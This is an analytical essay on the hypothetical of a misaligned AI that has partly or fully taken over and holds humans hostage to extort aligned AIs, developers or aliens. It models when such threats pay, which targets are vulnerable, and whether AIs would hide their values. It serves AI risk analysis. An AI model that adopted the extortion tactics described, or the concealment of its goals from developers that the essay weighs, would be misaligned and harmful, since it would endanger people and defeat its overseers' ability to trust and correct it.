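# Humans as hostages in bargaining between a misaligned AI and other powerful agents

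## What would it mean for an AI to hold humans hostage?

In the hostage scenario, a hypothetical catastrophe, an AI that does not care about people threatens them because another powerful agent does care. Suppose that a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with what its developers intended, has seized a region with fifty million inhabitants. It wants computing hardware, much of which is controlled by an aligned AI elsewhere. The aligned AI acts on its developers' or humanity's values, and so cares what happens to people. The misaligned AI offers to let the inhabitants go on living as they do now if the aligned AI transfers a fifth of its data centres, and threatens to cut off their food if it refuses. The misaligned AI need not hate the inhabitants to do this, but they are useful to it as hostages only because the aligned AI cares about them.

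The inhabitants in this story are hostages, meaning humans in the AI's power whose treatment it makes conditional on what another agent does. The aligned AI is the target, the agent from whom the misaligned AI demands something. Discussions of AI blackmail often conflate the two. Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* describes an AI that builds a doomsday weapon and blackmails humanity with it to win control of the world. In that case the threatened people are also the target, and they would give in out of fear for their own lives. In the hostage scenario, the inhabitants have nothing to decide and may never learn of the demand, and the threat's force depends on how much the aligned AI cares what happens to them.

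Who a misaligned AI could threaten depends on how much power it already holds. Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* counts an outcome as a takeover when misaligned AIs gain effectively all the power of Earth-originating civilizations, unless they bought it from humans in deals that they largely keep. After a full takeover like this, nobody on Earth has much that the AI couldn't simply take, so the target of any threat would have to be elsewhere, such as an alien civilization. After a partial takeover, as in the story of the data centres, governments or other AIs still have enough power to resist or bargain.

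People who worry about s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has existed so far, have taken the most interest in threats of this sort. Not every such threat is an s-risk. Starving fifty million people would be an atrocity, but history already contains famines of roughly that size. A threat could be an s-risk if the AI would torment its hostages for an enormously long time, or make vast numbers of simulated minds suffer because the target also cared about them. Without extortion, an AI with no interest in people would have no particular reason to make them suffer. It might ignore them, or kill them as a by-product of building things. Extortion would give it a reason to cause suffering, and to make that suffering worse than the target could bear.

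### Threats, offers and the baseline

A threat is a declared intention to do harm unless the target meets a demand, when the threatener would otherwise have no reason to do that harm. Most of the difficulty in applying this definition is in establishing the baseline, which here is what the AI would do with these people if no bargain were possible, for example because nobody who cared about them existed. If the AI would have left them alone, then "pay or they starve" is a threat, because the prospect of payment is its only reason to starve them. If the AI would have covered their farmland with factories anyway, then "pay and the factories go elsewhere" is an offer. The target may find both proposals equally repellent, but the possibility of a bargain makes people worse off in the first case and better off in the second.

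One way to tell extortion from a sale is to imagine that the AI becomes certain the target will never pay. An extortionist would then have no reason to go on, unless it cared about its reputation with other targets, and the people would be safe. A seller would go ahead with the industrial expansion that kills them. A target known for never paying therefore protects people from extortion but dooms them if the AI was only selling their survival. Greenblatt raises both possibilities. Aliens or other powerful agents might buy human survival by compensating a misaligned AI for keeping people alive through its expansion, and a small payment might be enough because this would take only a tiny share of the AI's resources. He also mentions that someone might use harm to humans as a threat. In both cases, an outside observer would see an AI asking for something in return for human lives.

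Whether a ransom demand is an offer or extortion depends on the baseline. A kidnapper who proposes to return a captive for money is proposing to make the family better off than it is now, so the demand counts as an offer if the baseline is set after the kidnapping, but as extortion if it is set the day before. Setting the baseline before the capture works well enough if an AI took people in order to sell them back, but it might have taken them for another reason. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that an AI on its way to power could need human labour until it has machines for the work, and might enslave some people to get it. If it then offers to free them for a payment, the payment covers a real loss. Once the machines arrive, the AI no longer loses anything by freeing the workers, so demanding the same payment becomes extortion.

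Sale has a different weakness because the seller draws up its own plans. An AI that intends to build on inhabited land is selling when it takes payment to build elsewhere. Once it learns that somebody will pay for this, it can route next year's expansion through towns it would otherwise have avoided, and each new proposal will look just like the earlier, honest one.

Hostage-taking can also resemble a protection racket. An AI that offers to shield a population from a pathogen released by a rival is offering a valuable service. Turchin and Denkenberger describe a nastier version, in which an AI creates a global danger and then demands full power because only it can avert the danger, which is true by the time it makes the demand. They add that an AI might also merely pretend that a danger exists. A target that looks only at the present situation can't tell whether the AI released the pathogen,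 because in either case people are at risk and one agent is in a position to help.

Asking about motives instead of dates does not settle the question either. Suppose an AI torments people because it values doing so, and offers to stop for a payment. By the baseline test this is trade, however grotesque, because the AI would torment people even if nobody could pay it to stop. But an agent that can rewrite its own goals might have adopted this one long ago because it expected to be paid to stop. The relevant baseline would then be how it behaved before the change, and it is hard to find a principled reason to go back that far and no further.

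A more basic doubt is whether the baseline is anything more than a human habit of mind. People treat "everyone minds their own business" as the natural baseline, but nothing in an agent's set of available actions singles one out as the baseline. If an agent could hand over a thousand units of something and offers a hundred, one can call that a gift of a hundred or a threat to withhold nine hundred. The best available fix is to ask how the AI would behave if the target did not exist. That question has a clear answer in simple cases, but a much less clear one when two powerful agents have spent years adjusting their plans to each other.

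These puzzles matter in practice because a sensible target would want to refuse threats but still accept trades that benefit both sides. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, a post for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Baumann finds it quite difficult to distinguish threats from such trades and thinks that getting machine-learning systems to detect threats reliably may be a critical problem. The data-centre story is an easy case only because it stipulates what the misaligned AI would have done otherwise, which a real target would have to guess.

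### A model of the bargain

Discussions that raise the hostage scenario are informal, but an expected-value calculation makes it easier to see what a threat needs in order to work. Let C be what the target loses by meeting the demand, and H what it loses if the AI carries out the threat. Let G be the value to the AI of what it demands, K what the AI loses by carrying out the threat, and S the resources it uses to hold hostages, including feeding them, guarding them and building around them. The target believes that harm will follow with probability q if it refuses and probability r if it complies.

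A target that refuses expects to lose qH. A target that pays loses C for certain and still expects to lose rH. Paying is better when C + rH is less than qH, which rearranges to

C < (q − r)H

The difference q − r measures how credible the threat is, meaning how strongly the target believes both that refusing will lead to harm and that complying will not.

For example, suppose H = 100 and C = 20, so that the target minds the harm five times as much as losing the hardware, and q = 0.3. The expected loss from refusing is then 30. If r = 0, the expected loss from complying is 20, so the target complies even though it thinks the AI is probably bluffing. If r = 0.15, the expected loss from complying rises to 20 + 15 = 35, so the target refuses. The two expected losses are equal at r = 0.1.

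So an AI can fail to get its ransom because it looks too ruthless as well as because it looks too soft. If the hostages will be in serious danger whatever the target does, the target has less reason to hand over the hardware. This is a problem for the AI in the scenario, because the target has no obvious reason to trust what it will do with the hardware after it has just seized fifty million people by force.

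Whether the AI gains from making the threat depends on how often targets give in. Call that probability y, and take r as zero for simplicity. With probability y the AI gains G. With probability 1 − y the target refuses, and the AI then carries out the threat with probability q, at a cost of K. It bears the cost S in every case. The threat is worth making if

yG − (1 − y)qK > S

With G = 20, K = 5, S = 1 and q = 0.3 as before, this becomes 20y − 1.5(1 − y) > 1, so the AI gains by making the threat once y exceeds 2.5/21.5, or about 0.12. It therefore needs to expect only about one target in eight to give in. Raising r to 0.15 hardly changes this threshold, although it was enough to reverse the target's decision in the example. Because the AI stands to lose little compared with the prize, whether the threat is worth making depends almost entirely on whether the target believes it.

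Neither inequality compares the target's values with the AI's. C and H are measured in the target's terms, and G, K and S in the AI's, so C and G are both set to 20 only for convenience. The calculation doesn't need a common scale for weighing a data centre against a life.

H does not appear in the AI's condition, so the harm to the hostages matters to the AI only because it makes targets more likely to give in. In the earlier case where r = 0.15 and the target refused, doubling the threatened harm to H = 200 raises (q − r)H to 30, which is more than 20, so the target gives in. A threatener that lacks credibility can therefore compensate by threatening greater harm, provided the larger threat leaves the threatener little worse off and the target still believes it. Baumann notes more generally that a threatener may want to make its threat as big as possible to force the other side to give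 in. However, a target might well find an extravagant threat less credible than a modest one.

In the model, hostages are harmed when the target refuses and the AI carries out its threat, which happens with probability (1 − y)q. If nine in ten targets give in, 3 in a hundred threats end in harm. At the break-even point, where threats are only just worth making for the AI, more than a quarter do. So if targets become less willing to give in, but not enough to stop the AI from making threats, each threat is more likely to end in harm, even if threats also become rarer.

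A value of y between 0 and 1 reflects the AI's uncertainty about the target. If the AI knew exactly how much the target cared about the hostages and what the target believed about q and r, it would know whether the target would give in, and it would have little reason to threaten a target that wouldn't. In this simple version, a threat can go wrong because of private information, meaning facts that one side knows and the other does not.

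The sign of K represents the baseline in the model. In a threat, K is positive because the AI would rather not do what it announces. In a sale, K is negative because the AI wanted to do the "harm" anyway, so the target can take q to be close to 1 without further assurance. Once the target has refused a threat, carrying it out would leave the AI 5 worse off and gain it nothing. An AI that looked only to the future would therefore not carry it out, and a target that understood this would set q at zero. The 0.3 in the example might come from the AI's concern for its reputation, or from a commitment that binds its later conduct even when breaking it would benefit the AI.

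This model leaves out a lot. The target makes no counter-offer, attempts no rescue, and faces the demand only once. A real target might face the same demand again next month, and other AIs might have heard that it gave in the first time. C can account for some of this if it includes what the target would lose to every future demand by giving in now, and it may then be far larger than the value of the hardware.

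### Where the idea comes from

One root of the idea is a puzzle that the blog Slate Star Codex credits to the researcher Stuart Armstrong. A confined AI, which can communicate with its keeper only through a text terminal, threatens to create several million conscious copies of him and torture each for a thousand subjective years unless he releases it. It then asks how sure he is that he is not one of the copies. That question is meant to make the keeper fear for himself. Without it, the AI would still be making an ordinary hostage threat, because it would control minds that someone outside cares about.

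People discussing the puzzle noticed that it looks bad for aligned AIs in general. Opponents can threaten an AI that cares about people by threatening to torture people, but they seem to have no comparable threat against an AI that cares only about making paperclips, the stock example of a pointless goal. Others objected that one can threaten a paperclip-maker by destroying paperclips or preventing their manufacture. That seems right, but the two sides may not be able to push each other equally far below their baselines. The aligned AI looks more exposed because its opponent can create new victims in territory it already controls, whereas the aligned AI has to reach paperclips to destroy them.

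Work on s-risks reached a similar idea from a different starting point. Baumann treats threats, whether in extortion or in an escalating conflict, as an important form of "agential" s-risk, in which suffering comes from what agents deliberately do to one another rather than from accident or indifference. In one of his examples, which is close to the hostage scenario, an AI system controls valuable financial or economic resources and has inferred human preferences. Another AI wants the resources. Its most effective threat may be to do whatever violates those preferences most, such as killing people, if it has the power to do so. The example takes up a few sentences in a post that is mainly about a proposed defence, which is to give an AI a surrogate goal. The AI would defend this added goal like its real one, so that threats target something harmless.

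In a passage on wars between AIs, Turchin and Denkenberger (around 2018) imagine an unfriendly AI that blackmails a friendly one by threatening to release a virus that would kill all humans. They point out that the friendly AI's concern for human wellbeing gives the unfriendly AI, which would otherwise be indifferent to humans, a reason to threaten them. The paper sets s-risks aside at the outset, so the threat it describes is extinction.

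A short exchange of forum comments later extended the argument to suffering. According to the first comment, if even one aligned AI exists, other AIs may have an incentive to blackmail it by inflicting terrible suffering on people now alive, so the danger depends on how likely it is that several powerful AIs will coexist. Success in aligning one AI would therefore create a target for blackmail that would not otherwise exist. A reply listed what would have to happen first: someone solves alignment, another AI appears before the aligned one can become dominant, and that other AI prefers blackmail to its other options. The response to this claimed, without argument, that the scenario becomes likely in a world of ten to a hundred AIs. More AIs do mean more pairs that might threaten each other, but that doesn't show that blackmail would be any AI's best option, which is arguably the weakest step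 in the argument.

In notes estimating how many people an AI takeover would kill, Greenblatt suggests threats as one possible reason anyone would want to do something terrible to a powerless group of humans. He says this would likely result in outcomes worse than death. He allows that the AI holding the humans might make the threat itself, or might carry out another system's threat in exchange for something. Greenblatt mentions the idea only in passing, calls the notes low-effort, and thinks it pretty unlikely overall that AIs would have active motives to kill humans.

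Little else has been written directly about the hostage scenario. None of these authors estimates how often targets would give in or what resources it would take to hold a population hostage, and none argues at any length that a misaligned AI would choose extortion over taking what it wants. Most claims about the scenario draw on the much larger literature on threats and bargaining in general, and on kidnappers and states. It is not always safe to apply that work to an AI, which, unlike a kidnapper, might be able to copy its captives or let the other side inspect its mind to check whether it means its threat.

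## Which agents could be coerced by threats to humans?

A misaligned AI can coerce an agent by threatening humans only if the agent cares about those humans, has something the AI wants, can receive the AI's demand, and can neither rescue the hostages nor destroy the AI before it harms them. This list is an inference from general work on extortion, because the few authors who mention the hostage scenario don't say what would make an agent a suitable target.

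The first condition for any kind of coercion is that the threat must be to something the agent values. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023), a paper on how AI systems can benefit or wrong people, makes this point by drawing on Robert Nozick's account of coercion. When the threat is to hostages, the agent has to value those particular people. An AI that a government has trained to protect its own citizens might give up a great deal to save a captured city at home and nothing to save one abroad.

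The second condition is easier to meet than it seems from the data-centre story. The AI might want hardware or energy, but it might also want the target to leave it alone, and any agent strong enough to interfere with it can offer that. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on what makes extortion feasible, suggests that a potential victim could accumulate resources that are useless to threateners, such as knowledge, instead of flexible ones such as money. An aligned AI would struggle to follow this advice because it needs computing hardware, which is useful for almost any goal.

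A target could in principle protect itself by cutting off communication, because an agent that can't hear a demand can't give in to it. It would have to do so before the AI took hostages, and the AI would have to know. Otherwise the AI might issue the threat anyway and harm people when no answer came. Cutting off communication would also rule out peaceful deals, including one in which the target offers the AI something to spare people it would otherwise kill as a side effect of building things.

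The AI needs a target that has something it wants but can't rescue the hostages, and these conditions tend to conflict. An agent with plenty of what the AI wants is usually strong enough to fight for its people, while an agent too weak to fight may have nothing worth demanding. The most promising targets can stop the AI from taking what it wants by force but can't get the hostages out. Quite a wide range of agents may fit this description, because killing captives is much faster than freeing them. A target with ten times the AI's resources might still fail to reach fifty million people before the AI killed them.

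### The candidates

Since a complete takeover leaves no target on Earth, every candidate here presupposes a partial one.

An aligned AI that survived is the obvious candidate. It cares about the hostages by definition, and whether it meets the other conditions depends mostly on how far it has fallen behind. In the AI Futures Project's fictional scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the leading company enters 2027 with two competitors only one month behind. How much a month matters depends on the speed of growth. If the resources an AI commands doubled every month, the follower would have half as much as the leader, enough that the leader would lose a lot in a fight and have reason to bargain. If they doubled every week, the follower would have about a sixteenth as much, and the leader might prefer to take what it wanted.

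A rival developer is a less clear-cut case, because its AI may be obedient without caring about anyone. The misaligned AI would then have to coerce whoever gives the orders. An executive or a board would be deciding about millions of strangers, perhaps with their own families among the hostages, and the misaligned AI could threaten those few people instead of a population. But they might not be free to concede, since their government could forbid it. The developer's AI would be useful for planning a rescue, so the misaligned AI might well demand first that the developer switch it off.

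A second misaligned AI might be a target if it picked up a slight concern for humans in training. But it would concede only a little to protect them, and its concern might not extend to the people who actually exist. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that even an AI with many humanlike preferences would probably turn out badly for people, because missing one crucial preference is enough. Such an AI might like the idea of human-shaped minds and be content to make new ones after the hostages died.

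The two AIs might also prefer cooperating to threatening each other. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that AIs with different goals would team up against people, contrary to proposals to keep several misaligned AIs in check by playing them off against one another. In such an alliance, an AI with a slight fondness for humans could ask for some of them to be spared as part of the deal. That would be an ordinary trade, and it would probably leave both AIs better off than a hostage crisis would.

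Human groups outside the AI's control, such as a military unit or the staff of a chip factory, easily meet three of the conditions. They care about the captives, the AI can contact them, and they have little hope of a rescue. But they might not have anything the AI wants. Early on they could have a lot: weapons, physical access to machines, and skilled work that the AI cannot seize because nobody has done it yet. Most of this loses its value once the AI has robots that can do the work and defences against the weapons. The same is true of governments, though they start with far more.

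### Can the target threaten back?

The aligned AI is more exposed to threats because, by its values, a world with enough suffering is worse than an empty one, and an opponent could threaten to create such a world. The worst an opponent can do to a paperclip-maker is leave it with no paperclips and no prospect of making any, because a goal of making paperclips doesn't give the AI anything to positively disvalue.

 

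An AI that is indifferent to humans still has a lot to lose. Whatever its goal, it needs hardware, energy, and to keep running with that goal intact. If the target of its threat can wreck its data centres, the target can threaten all of these. Deterrence works if the AI expects to lose more than it gains by making the threat, even if the two sides can't do each other equal harm.

In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money at a cost to her of $500, and she demands $1,000 for not pressing it. If Bob also has a button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers, carrying out her threat costs her $2,500 instead of $500. The harm she can do to Bob for each dollar she loses falls from $20 to $4.40.

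Applying the same fivefold increase to the bargaining model raises K, the amount the AI loses by carrying out the threat, from 5 to 25. The threat is then worth making only if 20y − 7.5(1 − y) > 1, where y is the chance that the target gives in. This requires y to be above about 0.31, compared with 0.12 without the counter-threat. Retaliation on this scale would therefore deter an AI that expected one target in five to give in, but not one that expected half of them to.

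Pressing the button also harms Bob, and in the hostage scenario that harm could be enormous. If the AI keeps its data centres in the same cities as its captives, bombing the data centres means bombing the captives too. The threatened agent can avoid this by retaliating only after the hostages are dead, when it has less left to protect. The essay also suggests deterring the AI by punishing it merely for making a threat, but this would be difficult because the hostages would still be alive.

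*The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019) considers the more general premise that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures about as much flexible influence. The premise still holds under extortion if the target never gives in, even though humans can make only a weaker version of the threat. The target then keeps all its influence, but the hostages suffer. Wei Dai, replying to paulfchristiano, complained that people switch between two readings of the assumption, one about influence and the other about whether things turn out well. With hostage-taking, the first could hold while the second failed badly.

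### How much would a caring agent pay?

In the bargaining model, the most a target would give up is (q − r)H, the credibility of the threat multiplied by the loss the target fears. Suppose credibility is still 0.3, and the misaligned AI holds all eight billion living people hostage and threatens to kill them. A surviving aligned AI controls resources that could, over a very long future, support a billion lives for every person alive now, or 8 × 10¹⁸ lives. These numbers are invented, but people do hold the moral views described below.

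An AI that valued each existing person without limit would hand over everything, even if the threat's credibility were 0.03. It would refuse only when paying endangered other existing people. Suppose the misaligned AI held fifty million hostages and everyone else was free. Paying would save 15 million lives in expectation. But the AI would refuse if paying also added more than about 0.2 percentage points to the chance of a takeover that killed the other 7.95 billion people, because paying would then cause more expected deaths than it prevented.

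An AI that counted all lives equally, regardless of when people live, would concede almost nothing. If all eight billion people were held hostage, refusing would mean an expected loss of 0.3 × 8 × 10⁹ = 2.4 × 10⁹ lives, so the AI would give up at most 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its resources. If it owned a million data centres, it would give up less than a thousandth of one.

The misaligned AI could still extort that AI, but not by threatening the people now alive. Suppose the misaligned AI has comparable resources and threatens to use them to run 8 × 10¹⁸ simulated minds, each with a life as bad as an ordinary life is good. The most the target would give up then rises to 30 per cent of everything it has. But carrying out this threat would use up resources that the misaligned AI wants for itself, which makes the threat harder to believe.

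Many people would probably want something in between, an AI that cares about the long future but also takes promises seriously. Suppose it gives 90 per cent of its weight to what its resources could eventually achieve, and 10 per cent to keeping a promise to protect everyone now alive. By its own values, giving up a share c of its resources is a loss of 0.9c, and losing the hostages is a loss of 0.1. It gives in to the threat if 0.9c is less than 0.3 × 0.1, so it would give up as much as about 3.3 per cent of its resources. That is roughly a hundred million times what the impartial AI would give up for the same people.

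Rules can also push the other way. If the same AI has a rule against rewarding hostage-takers, and counts breaking it as a loss of 0.05, then even the smallest payment costs more than the 0.03 it would avert. It refuses every demand. (Whether such a rule would stop AIs from taking hostages in the first place is a separate matter.)

*Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that extortionists would target whichever agent they judged most vulnerable. This is a problem for designers of aligned AI, because the AI that puts living people above everything else, as many of those people would ask it to, is also the one most worth threatening.

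### Would AIs hide what they care about?

The forum commenter who worried that an aligned AI would attract blackmail also suggested that AIs would foresee this danger and keep their real preferences secret. Neither humans nor other AIs would then know which AIs were aligned.

An AI that cares about people would have to hide this very well to avoid being threatened. In the original model, the threat was worth making if the chance of payment exceeded about 0.12. If an AI that cares about people gives in half the time, the threat is worth making once the threatener thinks there is more than a 23 per cent chance that its target cares. An aligned AI would find it hard to keep suspicion that low, since its developers have probably announced what they were trying to build. It would also have to avoid actions that reveal its values, such as evacuating a city ahead of a flood, and letting the city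 drown to keep the secret would give up much of the point of being aligned.

An aligned AI that hides its concern for humans also loses potential allies. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that potential victims could pledge to support each other against threateners, and that spreading opposition to extortion would make it less profitable. Aligned AIs that all pretended to be indifferent to humans would not recognize each other, so they could not promise joint retaliation and each would face the threat alone. Humans who might otherwise have given such an AI more hardware or authority would also have no reason to trust it. They might shut it down, and they would be right to worry about an AI that deceived its developers about its goals.

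Misaligned AIs have the opposite incentive, to pretend to care about humans so that people trust them. This pretence might protect aligned AIs more than their own secrecy would. If many AIs were pretending, a threatener would waste many of its threats on agents that didn't mind if the hostages died, though the hostages might die anyway.

### How many powerful AIs does it take?

The commenter guesses that 10 to 100 AIs would make blackmail likely, but according to the forum reply, blackmail requires a solution to alignment, a second AI that arrives in time, and a preference for blackmail over other tactics.

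The first two requirements are more likely to be met when there are more AIs. Suppose each AI has a one in ten chance of being aligned, independently of the rest. With only one AI, there can't be both a threatener and a target. The chance of having at least one aligned and one misaligned AI is 18 per cent with two AIs, 65 per cent with ten, and nearly 100 per cent with a hundred. Assuming independence probably overstates these chances, because developers copy each other's methods and a flaw in one AI may well be present in most of them.

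These mixed worlds are also the ones in which people have some protection. *The polarity problem draft* estimates that a world with one dominant AI is about as likely to be safe as that AI is to be aligned. With several AIs, humanity might survive even if most were misaligned, provided that enough were aligned, or might keep some influence by joining coalitions as small states do. So a world without any agent that could be coerced by threats to humans isn't necessarily better, because it may have no powerful agent that would object to what happens to them.

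The third requirement, that blackmail beats the alternatives, is harder to establish from the number of AIs alone. The best argument for the commenter's guess is that blackmail only has to beat them occasionally. Ten aligned and ninety misaligned AIs form 900 pairs of one aligned and one misaligned AI. If each pair had an independent 1 per cent chance of producing a threat, at least one threat would be almost certain. With one aligned AI and nine misaligned ones, the chance would be under 9 per cent. But the chances probably aren't independent, because whatever makes blackmail unattractive to one AI, such as the possibility of an alliance, would tend to make it unattractive to the others too. And ninety AIs can't all hold the same eight billion people, so most of them would have no hostages unless they created some.

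Threats also work differently when there are many agents. *Factors of extortion scenarios* says that threats are pointless among agents who never give in and quickly punish extortionists, and more worthwhile where most agents are indifferent or likely to give in. If ten aligned AIs all care about the same hostages, they can retaliate together, and the threatener can gain less from each of them. They can also free-ride, each hoping that another will give in. Several misaligned AIs might threaten the same target at once and try to outdo each other with worse and worse threats. The target couldn't satisfy all of them, so some might carry out their threats. The essay tentatively predicts that this competition would work badly for the threateners, because a target facing many demands has more reason to refuse them all.

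## Would a misaligned AI keep humans alive for their value as hostages?

After a full takeover, a misaligned AI would have nobody on Earth left to threaten, but it might one day meet an alien civilization that cares about humans. Killing everyone would be irreversible and would leave the AI with no humans to trade or hold hostage, whereas if it kept some people alive, it could still kill them later if nobody came. If keeping them alive takes few enough resources, even a small chance of meeting someone who would bargain for them is a reason to wait. This is an argument from option value, the value of keeping a choice open until one knows more.

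Most people who discuss the argument imagine a trade in which someone gives the AI something in exchange for letting humans live. Applying the argument to extortion is an inference, but a small one, because the AI needs captives in both cases.

### What sparing people would cost

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt expects that an AI with no reason to spare people would kill them as a by-product of industrial growth, perhaps by boiling the oceans or taking the planet apart. Sparing them would mostly just delay the AI. It could grow at full speed until it was able to build shelters, pause to move people into them, and then resume. He thinks the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year. Delay matters to an AI that plans to spread through space, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach. But so many galaxies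 would remain that Greenblatt estimates the loss at well under a billionth of the AI's long-run resources.

Leaving the Earth intact would delay the AI longer, but Greenblatt thinks this too would probably take less than a billionth of its resources. Keeping people only as uploads, which are brain scans that a computer can run, might take about a trillionth. After the delay, upkeep would take very little. He estimates that giving humanity an entire star would use far less than one part in 10²⁰ of a patient AI's resources.

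In a reply to Nate Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano guessed that killing humans would give an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, which is similar to Greenblatt's figure. Neither offers a detailed model, and both figures depend heavily on how long the delay would be.

Greenblatt doubts that a takeover would kill everyone, partly because keeping humans alive would take few of the AI's resources. He guesses that the chance of extinction after a takeover is about 25 per cent, and that if humanity survives, about 35 per cent of people would die. Together, these figures give an expected death toll of roughly half of everyone alive. He expects survivors partly because outside agents might reward the AI for sparing people, but also because the AI might care about people slightly for their own sake.

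In a later comment, Greenblatt guessed that there was a 35 per cent chance that AIs would care enough on their own account to use a ten-billionth of their resources to keep humans alive. He thought there was a 75 per cent chance that trade would give them enough incentive to do so, provided that they cared about the kinds of trade he had in mind and that nobody offered more for some other outcome. Those kinds include acausal trade, in which agents who cannot communicate strike a bargain by each acting on its prediction of the other. The 75 per cent is therefore not an estimate of the chance of meeting aliens or of an AI taking hostages. One reader of Greenblatt's post gave trade with aliens, acausal or otherwise, only a 5 to 10 per cent chance of making an AI spare people.

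### A small chance of a large payment

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the AI sees a 1 per cent chance of meeting an agent that would give resources in exchange for living humans, and expects the offer to be a millionth of what the AI will eventually control. The expected gain is 0.01 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁸, or ten billionths, and keeping everyone alive takes at most about one billionth. The AI should therefore keep them alive, and for an offer of this size it should do so as long as the chance of receiving it is above 0.1 per cent. If the AI planned to extort the resources, it would also have to allow for refusals. If half of all targets gave in, the expected gain would fall to five billionths, which is still more than the upkeep, leaving aside what the AI would lose by carrying out its threats.

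A millionth of the AI's resources is a lot for the buyer to hand over for eight billion people. If a billionth is about one galaxy, as a commenter on Greenblatt's post supposed, a millionth is a thousand galaxies. In the earlier example of a threat to kill everyone now alive, the aligned AI that counted all lives equally would give up at most 0.3 billionths of its resources. If it controlled about as much as the misaligned AI, that would be less than it takes to keep people physically alive, so keeping them as hostages wouldn't be worthwhile even if the two AIs were certain to meet. The AI that gave a tenth of its weight to a promise to protect the living would give up as much as 3.3 per cent. Even a one in thirty million chance of extorting that much would justify keeping everyone alive.

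So the calculation depends less on exactly how many resources it would take to spare people than on whether anyone would give up a tiny share of their vast resources to do it. People have argued at length about whether the misaligned AI itself would. The commenter who brought up galaxies pointed out that a galaxy is still a hundred billion stars, however many others the AI owns. Someone who much prefers peaches to apples buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of their fruit budget on apples. In the same way, an AI that slightly liked having humans around might still choose the extra galaxy every time.

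Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, in which an agent would give up a small share of whatever it has, even after it learns how rich it is. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. Christiano adds that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people would spend far more than that on all sorts of goals, including treating fictional characters well.

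Yudkowsky disagrees in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He calculates that an AI that had enclosed the Sun to collect its energy would lose about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of that energy by leaving a gap for the Earth. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77, and says Arnault would refuse.

This seems to me a fair objection to relying on an AI's generosity, but an AI needn't be generous to keep hostages. Arnault may not give $77 to a stranger, but he might well spend $77 on something that he had a one in ten chance of selling for $10,000. There still has to be a buyer, though, and that agent would have to give up some of its galaxies for people it had never met, so the doubts about slight motives apply to the buyer instead. Greenblatt accepts that nearly all such agents might have better uses for their resources, but he thinks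 a tiny fraction of these agents could be enough.

### Why an AI might not wait

An impatient AI would care much more about a month's delay. Greenblatt says that slight motives to spare people might not be enough if the AI would lose much more than a millionth of what it valued by waiting a month. In the example, the expected payment was only a hundredth of that millionth. An impatient AI would also value the payment less, since an alien buyer might not arrive for millions of years. But Greenblatt points out that impatient AIs would have less reason to take over and would be more inclined to accept deals from humans.

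Competition can make even a patient AI hurry. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. If every AI moved a few days faster, they would collectively gain almost nothing in the long run, but an AI that got ahead of the others could take a much larger share.

This is a problem for the hostage scenario because the AI can wait after a full takeover but has no known target, while after a partial takeover there may well be a target, but the AI may be racing against it. The AI could avoid the delay of building shelters by leaving people where they already live, as in the story of the data centres, and keeping them only while it bargained. In the meantime, it would have to do without the land and anything else it needed from the region.

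Keeping people alive may also be dangerous for the AI. Soares argues that humans who have just built one superintelligence could build another, and that killing them would be easier than monitoring them well enough to prevent it. Someone replied in the same discussion that several superintelligent guards for each human would take few resources compared with keeping the humans fed. That seems right for an AI that has already won, but one that is still fighting may have no guards to spare.

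People also disagree about how many humans an AI would kill while taking power. Some of Greenblatt's commenters expect it to release an engineered virus as soon as it has enough robots to manage without people. Greenblatt doubts that this would usually help, because an AI that is steadily gaining power has little reason to risk provoking a stronger response. He asks whether killing 90 per cent of people would improve its chances much more than killing 30 per cent, and notes that human coups are surprisingly bloodless. His critics object that coup leaders want people to rule over, whereas an AI would not. An AI that expected to need hostages would have some reason to keep people alive, but perhaps not very many, since killing 99 per cent of humanity would still leave it with eighty million captives.

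Finally, the AI might never get around to it. Greenblatt observes that human organizations are very bad at pursuing tiny priorities that need few resources but are unrelated to their main work, and he thinks it plausible, though unlikely, that an AI would be too. Accepting a small delay now for possible compensation in the distant future could easily be one of those priorities.

### Substitutes for living people

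The calculation so far has compared keeping everyone alive with keeping nothing. But an AI that wanted something to sell or threaten could also keep brain scans, a few captives, or the information needed to make new minds.

In the example, keeping everyone alive brings an expected payment of ten billionths and costs one billionth, for a net gain of nine. Scans cost almost nothing. So if a buyer would pay more than about 90 per cent as much for scans as for living people, the AI does better to scan everyone and let their bodies die. This threshold falls as the expected payment for living people falls. If that payment were only two billionths, scans would have to fetch just over half as much.

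Scans may also appeal to more buyers. A commenter told Greenblatt that the AI could restore people from their scans for a buyer who wanted them alive, and could also sell the scans to a buyer who was merely curious about humans. Having both options might bring the AI better offers. Greenblatt replied that keeping people alive is not much harder for the AI than keeping scans. The main drawback of both shelters and scans is the delay while the AI rounds people up, and he thinks the two delays would be comparable. If so, even a slightly better offer for living people could save them. He also expects much of the effort to keep humans alive to come from agents who wanted to satisfy humans' preferences, and many humans would not want an AI to scan them.

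Soares is sceptical of the idea. In a reply to Greenblatt, he called the sale of backups to aliens a specific and narrow outcome, and said that most versions of it would involve a step that most people would call death. The AI might sell several copies of the same person, a copy might first wake in an alien zoo billions of years from now, or the aliens might alter its mind before restoring it. He had already granted in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI might plausibly save people's brain states and sell them. But he objected that people who ask why an AI would kill them are hoping it will leave them alone, which is very different from having their brain states sold.

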